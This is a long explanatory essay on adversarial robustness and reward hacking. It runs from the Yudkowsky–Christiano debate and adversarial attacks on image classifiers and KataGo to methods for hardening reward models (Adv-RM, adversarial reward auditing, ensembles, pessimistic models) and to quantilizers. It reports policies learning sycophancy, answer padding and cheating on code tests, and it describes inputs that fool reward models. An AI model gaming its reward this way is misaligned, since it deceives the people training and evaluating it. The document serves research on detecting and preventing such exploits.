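In 2018 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about whether these errors would go away. Christiano's research plan relied on training powerful systems by gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. Yudkowsky wrote that he expected "weird squiggles" in any system trained this way. These would be inputs that look typical of the training data but get an answer nobody intended.

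He did not expect anyone to have a competitive form of supervised learning without squiggles by the time people were building human-level AI. He also thought that no feasible increase in computing power would remove them. He said he would recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars to work on the problem if Goodfellow could use it.

Christiano thought networks most likely fail on adversarial inputs because they have too little capacity and data. A network needs to be larger to classify every slight variation of natural pictures correctly than to get most of them right. With enough capacity and data, training on adversarial inputs would probably produce a robust network. He also objected that Yudkowsky seemed to imagine training on normal inputs and then searching for abnormal ones, whereas developers could keep training on whatever strange inputs the system generated.

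Christiano also didn't need a perfect boundary, because he wanted a model that never fails in a way people can't recover from, and the model could leave a wide margin around such failures. Another participant in the discussion objected that an AI with a big task, such as preventing nuclear war, can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate, smaller problem, because all of its reasoning affects whether a catastrophe happens.

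Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views were closer than they sound. Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI grew, without a lot of new work each time. He took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that they wouldn't.

### Training on adversarial inputs

Six years later, the blogger Zack Davis (2024) returned to this disagreement in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* and thought newer experiments gave some support to Christiano. Much of the argument rests on adversarial training, in which developers alter inputs to fool a network while it is learning and train it to classify them correctly.

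Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on examples from their one-step attack. This lowered its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, because random noise almost never contains the combinations of pixel changes that cause errors.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a formula. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Adversarial training minimizes

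average over pictures of [the largest loss that any permitted change can cause].

Adversarial training replaces each picture's own loss with the worst loss in its neighborhood. An attack can approximate that worst loss by taking many small gradient steps instead of one, returning to the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it. Networks trained on the one-step attack with large changes learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the stronger many-step attack.

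| | Handwritten digits | Small color photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel | 30% of the full range | 3% of the full range |
| Accuracy after ordinary training, no attack | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy after adversarial training, no attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy after adversarial training, strongest attack on the network itself | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Larger networks did better against attacks, as Christiano's account predicts. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network against a strong attack, the network gave every picture the same label, although it could learn to classify ordinary pictures accurately. But they called the 45.8% accuracy on attacked photographs "far from satisfactory".

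Davis was impressed by the changes needed to fool the robust digit network. With a large enough budget, the search might delete part of the loop of a 9, for example, so that people also see a 4 or a 7, instead of producing what looks like random noise.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this on people. They measured the size of a change to an image as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. On this scale, two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. They trained networks to resist changes of up to 3, then searched for changes of up to 30 that would make those networks misclassify animal photographs. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

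With changes of size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the search aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size found with ordinary networks had almost no effect on people. The robust networks' categories are therefore much closer to human ones than ordinary networks' are, though changes had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled the robust networks.

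Davis took this result as a clue that better and perhaps more resource-intensive methods might remove the squiggles, while calling this a nonexpert's view. The result is less encouraging for Hibbard's proposal. Pictures found by searching against a network changed people's answers, so a recognizer that classified exactly as people do at a glance would have exploitable inputs too.

### Objections to Davis

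One commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* thought that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on particular features, and that unforeseen kinds of attacks would still work. The commenter also doubted that the method could be extended to a superintelligence, which is also a problem for reward models.

The same commenter saw the emphasis on fine texture as a sign that networks have a different inductive bias from people. Another replied that this difference shrinks with scale. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape 96% of the time, and a vision network with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time. The first commenter asked whether scale had caused the improvement or whether researchers had designed for it. The second conceded that adversarial inputs for such networks "definitely still exist" and would just look less weird. The 87% figure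 therefore shows that the two inductive biases have become more alike on average, but it is weak evidence about the worst case.

Another objection was that many important categories have no smooth boundary to learn. For example, a small change to a business plan could make it unprofitable. Davis answered, correctly, that a boundary can exist without being smooth. But a very irregular boundary would presumably take more data to learn, and the experiments with digits and animals provide little evidence about categories with such boundaries.

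### Superhuman Go programs

Other commenters brought up the board game Go. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It combines a learned judgment of positions with a search through possible moves, much like the machine in the smiley-face story.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that researchers trained solely to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it by getting it to make serious blunders, but according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), amateur human players easily beat them. The best-known attack works because KataGo misevaluates stones connected in a ring. It can succeed even when KataGo uses ten million steps of search per move, so deeper search doesn't reliably make up for the faulty evaluation. One of the researchers learned the attack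 and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers still beat the strongest network from the end of 2023. One of them won 91% of games with a trick that didn't involve rings, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. The defense is only a limited test of Christiano's prediction, since a few tenths of a percent of practice games may be far from enough.

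Strength and robustness can also diverge in games other than Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studied programs for a digital card game that were closely matched against each other. When each program faced an opponent trained to exploit it, their results differed by 28 points. The study trained only one such opponent for each program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

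These results count against Hibbard's charge that the smiley-face story contradicts itself. KataGo plays Go, the one activity it was built for, at a superhuman level, yet it makes mistakes that an amateur can see. But KataGo has no general intelligence, and a fixed copy of it can't learn from a defeat. A human professional who lost to the ring attack would study the game and probably not lose the same way again. Hibbard could reasonably expect a superintelligence to learn from its mistakes too, as long as it wanted to correct the recognizer instead of exploiting it.

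### How far robustness has come

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many proposed defenses, reviewed a decade of work on image classifiers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, around 2024. On the same set of small photographs that Mądry and colleagues used, the best accuracy under attack rose steadily until 2020. Progress then flattened out, despite some nine thousand papers on adversarial inputs. At the earlier rate, accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk.

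Many of the published defenses had never worked. Carlini demonstrated this on a defense from a leading security conference. Its accuracy appeared to rise under attack, but changing one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction along the gradient cut accuracy from 92% to 5%.

Carlini thought language classifiers might be easier to defend than image classifiers, because a text contains far fewer numbers to adjust than a picture. But progress on them is harder to measure, because text changes in whole words and an attacker can't simply follow a smooth gradient. Carlini could tell within two days whether a defense for images worked, and doubted that anyone could judge a language model defense that quickly. A failed attack on a language classifier is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier.

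Overall, Yudkowsky's forecast has held up better than Christiano's. Although networks and computing budgets have grown enormously since 2018, the known methods still leave errors that a search can find. The Go and card-game results show the same pattern in systems that plan. But Carlini's evidence on images doesn't cover the newest models, and *From Approximation to Emergence* still treats robustness on real images as unresolved in 2026.

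The evidence is less clear on Yudkowsky's stronger claim that no feasible amount of computing power would be enough. Larger networks became more robust in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, and the best-trained network in the sphere task had no errors left to find. The plateau might mean that adversarial training has reached its limit, or that the necessary capacity and data are still too expensive. Carlini suggested that the standard test may be too hard, because the attacker can examine the whole network and change any pixel. The test also counts a cat mistaken for a dog as a full failure, whereas Christiano hoped only to rule out catastrophic failures.

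## Reward models trained to resist adversarial inputs

Training against a reward model pushes a policy toward outputs that the model overrates, so the policy acts as an unintended attacker. In *CoRe* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on pairs of videos, froze it, and trained a video generator against it. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28 and image quality also dropped. Halfway through, the reward model was scoring the generated videos above real ones.

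Adversarial training had made image classifiers harder to fool, though far from safe. Several teams have since tried it on reward models.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training gives a reward model a loss for each labeled pair of answers:

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the labeler's choice).

If the model scores the preferred answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training minimizes the average over all the labeled pairs. Adversarial training minimizes

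average over prompts of [the largest loss on any pair an attacker can produce].

Suppose a reward model gets one pair in a million wrong, by ten points. That pair adds only about 0.00001 to the average loss, so ordinary training puts almost no pressure on the model to correct it. If an attacker can find the pair, it adds its full loss of 10 to the adversarial training objective. Successful adversarial training would limit the worst-case error on the inputs the attacker can find, and that error determines how much harm a search can do.

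Nobody can calculate the largest loss exactly, so developers approximate it by alternately training the reward model and a policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes one version, in which developers train the reward model on all the human judgments collected so far, then train a policy to get the highest possible score from it. That policy finds the biggest exploit, and people presumably judge its answers in the next round.

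### Why preferences are harder than pictures

A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after each pixel is made slightly lighter or darker, so a program can produce millions of attacks with correct labels without human help. With text, even a one-word edit can change the correct label. Deleting "not" from "do not take these two drugs together" makes the answer dangerous, while a paraphrase can change every word and be just as good. A commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that adversarial training needs both a description of the attacks to expect and their correct labels, and that nearby examples can't supply those labels when the question is how good a situation is.

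Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so a high score isn't an error by itself. An attacker therefore has to find two answers that the model ranks in the wrong order, and someone has to know which answer is better.

### Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, get around the missing labels with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, has five steps:

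1. They take the reward model they want to strengthen, the target, and a second reward model that should make different mistakes.
2. They train a language model, the attacking policy, to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low.
3. They keep only the answers that the target scores above average for the prompt and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
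4. They pair each of these answers with a better-than-average ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the ordinary answer as preferred.
5. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one.

In the second step, R₁ is the target's score, R₂ the second model's score, and T the average target score of ordinary answers to the prompt. The attacking policy's reward is

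R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

The constant C ensures that the reward in the second case is always lower. The weight λ was around 10. If T is 0, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −3 with the second model gets a reward of 1 + 30 = 31. An answer that scores 2 and 1 gets 2 − 10 = −8, although its target score is higher. Without a large λ, the attacking policy could get high rewards for answers that both models score well but to different degrees, and these may simply be good answers. When the team weighted the models equally, the attack's success rate under a strict criterion fell from 93% to 16%.

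The filter in the third step requires a disagreement at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Disagreement barely correlated with a gold reward model's score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacking policy's answers. Disagreement is therefore usually a sign of a bad answer only when it is large.

Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target reward model and the gold model ranked a pair of answers in opposite orders. Adv-RM succeeded on 99.3% of training prompts. They also overoptimized a policy simply by training it for three times as long as was best for quality, and it succeeded on 8.3%. This policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, so the low figure doesn't mean the reward model was sound. Replacing words with synonyms worked on 9.6% of prompts, and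 rewriting answers in styles such as Shakespearean English never worked.

The team also attacked three leading reward models and had people and two language models judge the results.

| Reward model attacked | Success by human judges | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

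Bukharin and colleagues summarize this as over 80% success, which slightly overstates the result for the largest model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation.

These figures measure how easily ordinary reward models break. The evidence for the defense is that the same attack no longer worked after two rounds of retraining, and that policies could train for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell below its starting level. In the experiment with a gold model, retraining mainly prevented the later decline in the policy's quality and raised its peak only slightly. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours,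 compared with 224 for ordinary training.

### Defenses against several kinds of attack

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, get their labels from the way they build the attacks. They studied reward models alongside the models that rank pages for search engines, since all of these give texts a score. If someone adds typing errors or an unrelated sentence to an answer, the damaged version shouldn't score higher than the original. Training therefore adds a penalty,

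penalty = (score of damaged version − score of original)² if the difference is positive, and 0 otherwise.

To test the result, the team took answers that people had rejected and used a search to edit each one up to 512 times, stopping if it outscored the preferred answer. Attacks that inserted sentences counted as successful if they raised a good answer's score at all. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained against several attacks at once. The averages count a failed attack as 512 edits.

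| Attack | Ordinary model | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, swapped or repeated words | 93% succeed, 98 edits | 63% succeed, 276 edits |
| Word swaps chosen with the model's gradient | 95% succeed, 94 edits | 65% succeed, 272 edits |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 99% succeed, 49 edits | 97% succeed, 83 edits |
| An unrelated sentence | 2.33% succeed | 0.03% succeed |

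Training nearly eliminated the last attack, but the third still almost always worked and only took longer. Some of those successes may be real improvements, because enough sensible word swaps could correct a bad answer. Training against one kind of attack often did little against another. For example, training on small changes to the model's internal representation of words, a standard defense for language models, lowered the success rate of inserted sentences only from 2.33% to 1.99%.

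Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against both kinds of reward model. An AI judge preferred the policy from the robust model in 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 40% to 43%, with ties in the rest. The advantage was small but statistically significant. The better policies also had a lower KL divergence per token, so they had moved less from their starting point. This is consistent with the robust reward model having fewer exploits to move toward, but it isn't direct evidence of that, since a policy can also move for reasons unrelated to the reward.

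A stronger version of the training made the reward model slightly worse at predicting ordinary human choices, but policies trained against this reward model still beat those trained against the ordinary one. Robustness therefore seems to help in a way that a standard accuracy test would not detect.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a two-stage method that leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a detector to catch exploits.

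In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A second network, the Auditor, receives the numbers that the reward model computes internally just before its final score. From these it estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

reward model's score + weight × ln A − KL penalty,

so it gains by finding exploits that the Auditor misses. The two networks train against each other.

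The Auditor needs examples of exploitation, but not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is one. Beigi and colleagues look for answers that score higher than the one people preferred and also meet a second condition. In the reward model's internal representations, the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer must differ from the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

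In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and reduces the reward for suspicious answers while a new policy trains:

reward = reward model's score × A^γ.

In a test where the reward model could barely distinguish genuine answers from exploitative ones, the Auditor gave the genuine answers an average rating of 0.89 and the exploitative ones 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%.

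The team measured three kinds of exploitation: giving in to users who are wrong (sycophancy), padding answers, and cheating on programming tests. These are the results for one language model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
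| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues explain the last two rows by saying that retraining is a one-time repair that a policy can get around, whereas the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But a retrained reward model also scores every answer. The Auditor is frozen in the second stage, so multiplying its output by the reward model's score gives another fixed proxy, which a strong enough policy might also get around. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from detecting exploits better.

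Exploitation spread between tasks. When a Hacker was trained only to cheat on code, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. The defense also partly carried over. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut the average answer from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as much as one trained on length. But it reduced cheating on code only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. Sycophancy and padding seem to share something inside the reward model that cheating on code mostly lacks.

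### Ensembles

Before Adv-RM, the usual approach was to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares using the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. If three models score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6 and the lowest score is 0.1. Using the lowest score avoids overrating an answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it.

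*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested how often that condition fails. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, the researchers trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random choices made during training. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they disagreed about the answers that optimization produced. Two models with different initial training on text chose a different best answer from a set of 16 more than half the time. Combining models with different initial training worked better than using a single model or combining models that shared their initial training.

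Some exploits earned high scores from every reward model. Policies trained to write accurate summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. The reward models had learned from the same human choices, so anything misleading in those choices affected all of them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the errors of reward models average out to zero, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble of them approaches the result of training on the true reward. It also proves that an error shared by all the models remains. Suppose every model overrates an answer by 0.5 and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 25 models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.2 but leaves the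 0.5 unchanged.

The paper also shows how optimization magnifies the reward model's remaining errors. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy is the one the Boltzmann optimizer from the railway example would produce with a power of 1/λ. Overrating an answer by 0.5 therefore multiplies its probability, before rescaling, by an extra factor of e^(0.5/λ), which is about 2.7 when λ is 0.5 and about 148 when λ is 0.1.

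### Pessimistic reward models

Adv-RM labels an answer as bad and trains the reward model to agree. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use no such labels. They look for the reward model that minimizes

(score of the policy that does best against it − score of a reference policy) + β × loss on the human choices.

The first part lowers the scores of whatever the optimized policy writes, and the second keeps scores from falling so far that they contradict people's choices. As a result, the reward model gives an answer a high score only if the data support it. In practice, the optimized policy picks the best of 64 answers.

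Under their theorem, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The theorem assumes that some setting of the reward model's parameters gives exactly the true reward. Roughly, the data cover a policy if a reward model that is accurate on the data can't be badly wrong about that policy's answers. No set of photographs of people would cover a policy of making molecular smiley-faces in this sense.

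Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with an AI judge comparing each one with a human summary.

| Reward model | Wins with a KL penalty | Wins without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a penalty, the policy collapses when trained on the ordinary reward model but not when trained on the pessimistic one, even though the policy trained on the pessimistic model moved far from its starting point. This is the clearest case in which changing the reward model, rather than the search, prevents a collapse. However, the pessimistic model's 40.8% is barely better than the 40.2% that the ordinary model achieved with a penalty, and the experiment used language models of only a billion parameters.

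A pessimistic recognizer could give a molecular smiley-face a low score without learning that it isn't a smile, as long as nothing in the data required a high score. But training lowers the scores only of outcomes that the search produces and others that the network treats as similar. A search over 64 ordinary photographs would never produce a molecular smiley-face.

### Repairing known exploits

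*HARVE* (2026) repairs a reward model without retraining it. The researchers collected 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a matching exploit, covering 13 patterns of exploitation. All eight reward models they tested failed badly on some types. HARVE finds directions in a reward model's internal numbers that distinguish exploits from good answers, then removes the part of the scoring weights that points in those directions. If u is the list of weights and v is one such direction with length 1, the repaired weights are

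u − (u · v)v.

The score then no longer depends on v. This would also discard any information about quality that lies along v, but the models kept their general accuracy.

Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduce the exploits' effect on the policy without removing the exploits themselves. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would switch the answer from better than average to worse, or the reverse. If a tiny change is enough, the answer counts for less in training. Their method beat the alternatives in most of their tests.

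The most informative test of a repair is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model to reply to patients in counseling conversations, using a reward model built from psychologists' judgments. The reward kept rising, but scores on a separate counseling test rose and then fell. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". In a related run, another language model examined the replies during training and listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to reward, such as asking several questions at once.

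Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 new training pairs, each with a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed habits and a reply that had at least one. They added these to the original set of about 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the usual test barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against it, the counseling scores again rose and then fell as the reward kept rising. Most of the habits that emerged this time were different.

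When the team kept the original reward model and let the policy hold longer conversations, some of the same habits came back. This suggests that the different habits after retraining were not just due to chance. The retraining probably corrected many of the old errors, and the policy found others.

### What each reading predicts

On the misgeneralization reading, each round of adversarial training trains the reward model to classify another kind of answer correctly. If these corrections generalize, later attackers should find fewer and smaller errors, and eventually none that matter. On the optimization reading, each round only increases the amount of optimization needed to make the reward model fail. Exploits become harder to find, but a stronger search finds ones that are just as bad.

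Training can make a reward model's errors smaller or only make them rarer. If it reduces the largest error to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, no search can pick an answer more than 0.1 worse than the best one it considered. If it leaves the errors as large as before but makes them ten times rarer, someone picking the best of n answers needs ten times as many answers to run the same risk. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling grows with the logarithm of n, that adds only about 2.3 nats to the divergence a policy can safely reach.

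| After retraining | If errors became smaller | If errors became rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack as strong as in training | Finds little | Finds little |
| Much stronger attack | Finds little | Finds errors as bad as before |

Most published tests belong in the first row, so they can't distinguish between the two. For example, the attack on Adv-RM stopped working after two rounds, which is equally consistent with either.

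Two other results suggest that a reward model can learn about a whole category of exploits. Tamber and colleagues almost eliminated attacks that insert sentences, and what the Auditor learned about sycophancy carried over to length. But word swaps that fit the context still worked 97% of the time, though they needed more edits. Adv-RM allowed extra training steps, but it seems to have delayed the problem more than solved it.

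Baldo and colleagues' result matches neither prediction in its simplest form. Under the optimization reading, the second failure should require more pressure, but ordinary training was enough to cause one. The new exploits were also classification errors, which fits the misgeneralization reading only if there are many more categories of error than a list of 20 covers.

The evidence so far partly supports both readings. Adversarial training does correct categories, as the misgeneralization reading predicts, and some corrections generalize. The optimization reading has better predicted how the reward model as a whole behaves, because continued search has usually found another flaw. These results are weak evidence about the long run because they come from few rounds of retraining. Bukharin and colleagues settled on two rounds, and Baldo and colleagues retrained once, with about 15,000 new pairs.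 Christiano expected robustness to require more capacity and data than ordinary accuracy does.

A better experiment would vary the number of retraining rounds and the strength of the attack separately. Researchers could retrain a reward model for, say, ten rounds and save a copy after each one. They would then test every copy against several kinds of new attackers, including kinds not used in training, and vary the number of answers the attackers could try from a hundred to many millions. Careful judges who had no role in the training would measure how badly the reward model overrated the worst answer found.

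If the overrating shrank from round to round even under the strongest attacks, the remedy implied by the misgeneralization reading would work. If the overrating stayed the same and only the budget needed to find it grew, adversarial training would be postponing the failure. Comparing these models with reward models trained on the same number of new ordinary pairs would show how much of any improvement came from having more data.

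### A stronger attacker

Both Adv-RM and Adversarial Reward Auditing use attackers of modest size that write in ordinary language. The AI in the smiley-face story would be far more capable, and could use anything it can build. Robustness to these attackers may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to that AI. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gives random gibberish low scores, but scores gibberish found by search higher than GPT-5's answers. An attacker that writes only readable text would probably never have found these inputs, and its failure would have wrongly suggested that the reward model was robust.

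A failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness if the attacker's budget was small. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, smaller budgets made models look more robust than they were.

The commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* asked what attacks developers should prepare for when the attacker is a superintelligence optimizing the universe, and suggested that they might have to assume it can do anything. No training procedure can search every possible attack. Developers would have to train the reward model against weak attackers and rely on what it learns generalizing to strong ones, which again depends on its inductive bias.

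### Labels

Adv-RM uses the second reward model to decide what counts as a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses an exploit if both models overrate it. Reward models trained on similar human choices are likely to share some errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found. Adv-RM could also make the target less accurate. If the target correctly gives an unusual but excellent answer a high score and the second model gives it a very low one, Adv-RM labels the answer as worse than an ordinary one and trains the target on that label.

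Better judges would help, but the results depend heavily on which judge is used. For the 70-billion-parameter model, people rated 83% of the attacks successful, while Llama 405B rated only 24% successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the AI judges may have been vulnerable to the same exploits. A developer who relied on Llama 405B for labels would have discarded most of the useful examples.

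Human labels have the same weakness in a milder form. People aren't easily fooled by missing punctuation, but a capable attacker would look for answers that do mislead them. Adversarial training with human labels would then teach the reward model to approve those answers, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake. The commenter called it "scary" that human judgments of value may have adversarial examples, and also noted that asking people about enough cases would be slow and expensive.

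### Robust detectors and altered people

Adversarial training only makes a reward model agree with its labels, even if the labels are perfect and the attacker is unlimited. Suppose Hibbard's engineers used it to train a happiness detector. The attacker would propose molecular smiley-faces, mannequins and masks, and the engineers would label them not happy. Eventually the attacker might run out of look-alikes.

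It would also generate the case of the woman who wanted to be a surgeon until an AI changed her brain to make her love sorting buttons. She is happy, so the correct label is "happy", and training on her case would make the detector more confident in that label. The engineers could label her case as unacceptable instead, but then they would be training a detector of what people value, and would need to decide which changes to a person are acceptable. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, which may not catch failures that come from the preference data.

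## Limiting the search or relearning the measure

Adversarial training is meant to remove a recognizer's errors. Developers can also leave the errors in place and limit how hard the AI pursues the recognizer's score, so that it seldom reaches the outcomes the recognizer misjudges. Or they can keep revising the recognizer while the AI learns, so that no mistake lasts long. The smiley-face argument fails if either approach works, because it assumes that the AI picks the highest-scoring outcome it can reach and that nobody corrects the recognizer in time.

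### KL penalties and early stopping

With the usual KL penalty, which keeps a policy near its starting point, the policy trains on

reward = reward model's score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability).

If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.46 points. An unusual answer will therefore become common only if the reward model scores it high enough above other answers to outweigh the penalty. The penalty has little effect when β is small. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a β of 0.0001, so a policy with a KL divergence of 200 lost only about 0.02 points on average. Beyond roughly that divergence, policies trained on the first reward model had gold scores that fell below zero.

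With early stopping, developers save copies of the policy during training and keep the best one. To spot overoptimization, they need to evaluate the copies with something other than the reward model.

Both methods limit how far the policy moves on average, so they give weak protection against rare disasters. Suppose one in a million of the initial policy's answers is disastrous. A policy with a KL divergence of only 1 from the initial policy can give disastrous answers 9.5% of the time if it keeps all other answers in their original proportions.

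### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that does cover rare disasters. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a human trader might do, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top q of the distribution. It imitates the trader when q is 1 and turns into a maximizer as q approaches 0.

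No action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution, so

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

If a human trader does $10 of damage per decision on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most $1,000 on average. This bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of. Quantilizing gives the highest expected score of any selection method that meets the bound for every kind of harm.

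The table applies this to the proxy that gives its top score to one worthless outcome in a million and is otherwise correct.

| q | Chance of a worthless outcome | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.00001 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 0 |

A more intelligent quantilizer may rank the actions better, but its bound stays the same. A quantilizer can also keep the chance of disaster lower at the same KL divergence. With q = 0.37, the divergence is about 1, as in the example above, but the chance of disaster is at most 2.7 in a million instead of 9.5%.

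Cross and colleagues take their theorems as a reason to limit optimization, for instance with quantilizers. In their railway example, the results depend heavily on the trusted distribution. If all four settings of the switches are equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 causes a crash half the time, and the average value is 0.45, worse than choosing at random. If the trusted distribution instead comes from signal operators who cause a crash 0.1% of the time and otherwise choose evenly, the quantilizer causes a crash 0.2% of the time but raises the average value from the operators' 0.67 to 0.83. Molecular smiley-faces are an easy case for a quantilizer that imitates people, because people practically never make them.

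Limiting each decision separately gives weaker protection over a long series of decisions. A trading AI might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin flip as its trusted distribution. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the AI's trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, each trade is only twice as probable as under the coin flip, but the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as probable. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this but weakens the search. With q = 1/8, two separate choices can make a harmful pair up to 64 times as probable, while a single choice among pairs can make it at most 8 times as probable.

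### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues, whose main theorem says that a very capable agent needs an enormous amount of information about the target, also prove that a restrained agent can benefit from very little. This agent starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then chooses the mixture of policies that maximizes

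λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from an even mixture of the starting policies,

where λ is the optimization pressure. According to Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, a designer can be limited to any amount of information above zero, and there will still be some proxy and some λ that do better on average than the best uninformed policy. The main condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

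Suppose an agent can paint a house red or blue, and the owner is equally likely to want either. The right color is worth 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, so a blind choice is worth 0.5 on average. A proxy that favors the right color 60% of the time contains about 0.03 bits of information about what the owner wants. If λ is set so that the agent follows the proxy 70% of the time, the average value is 0.508.

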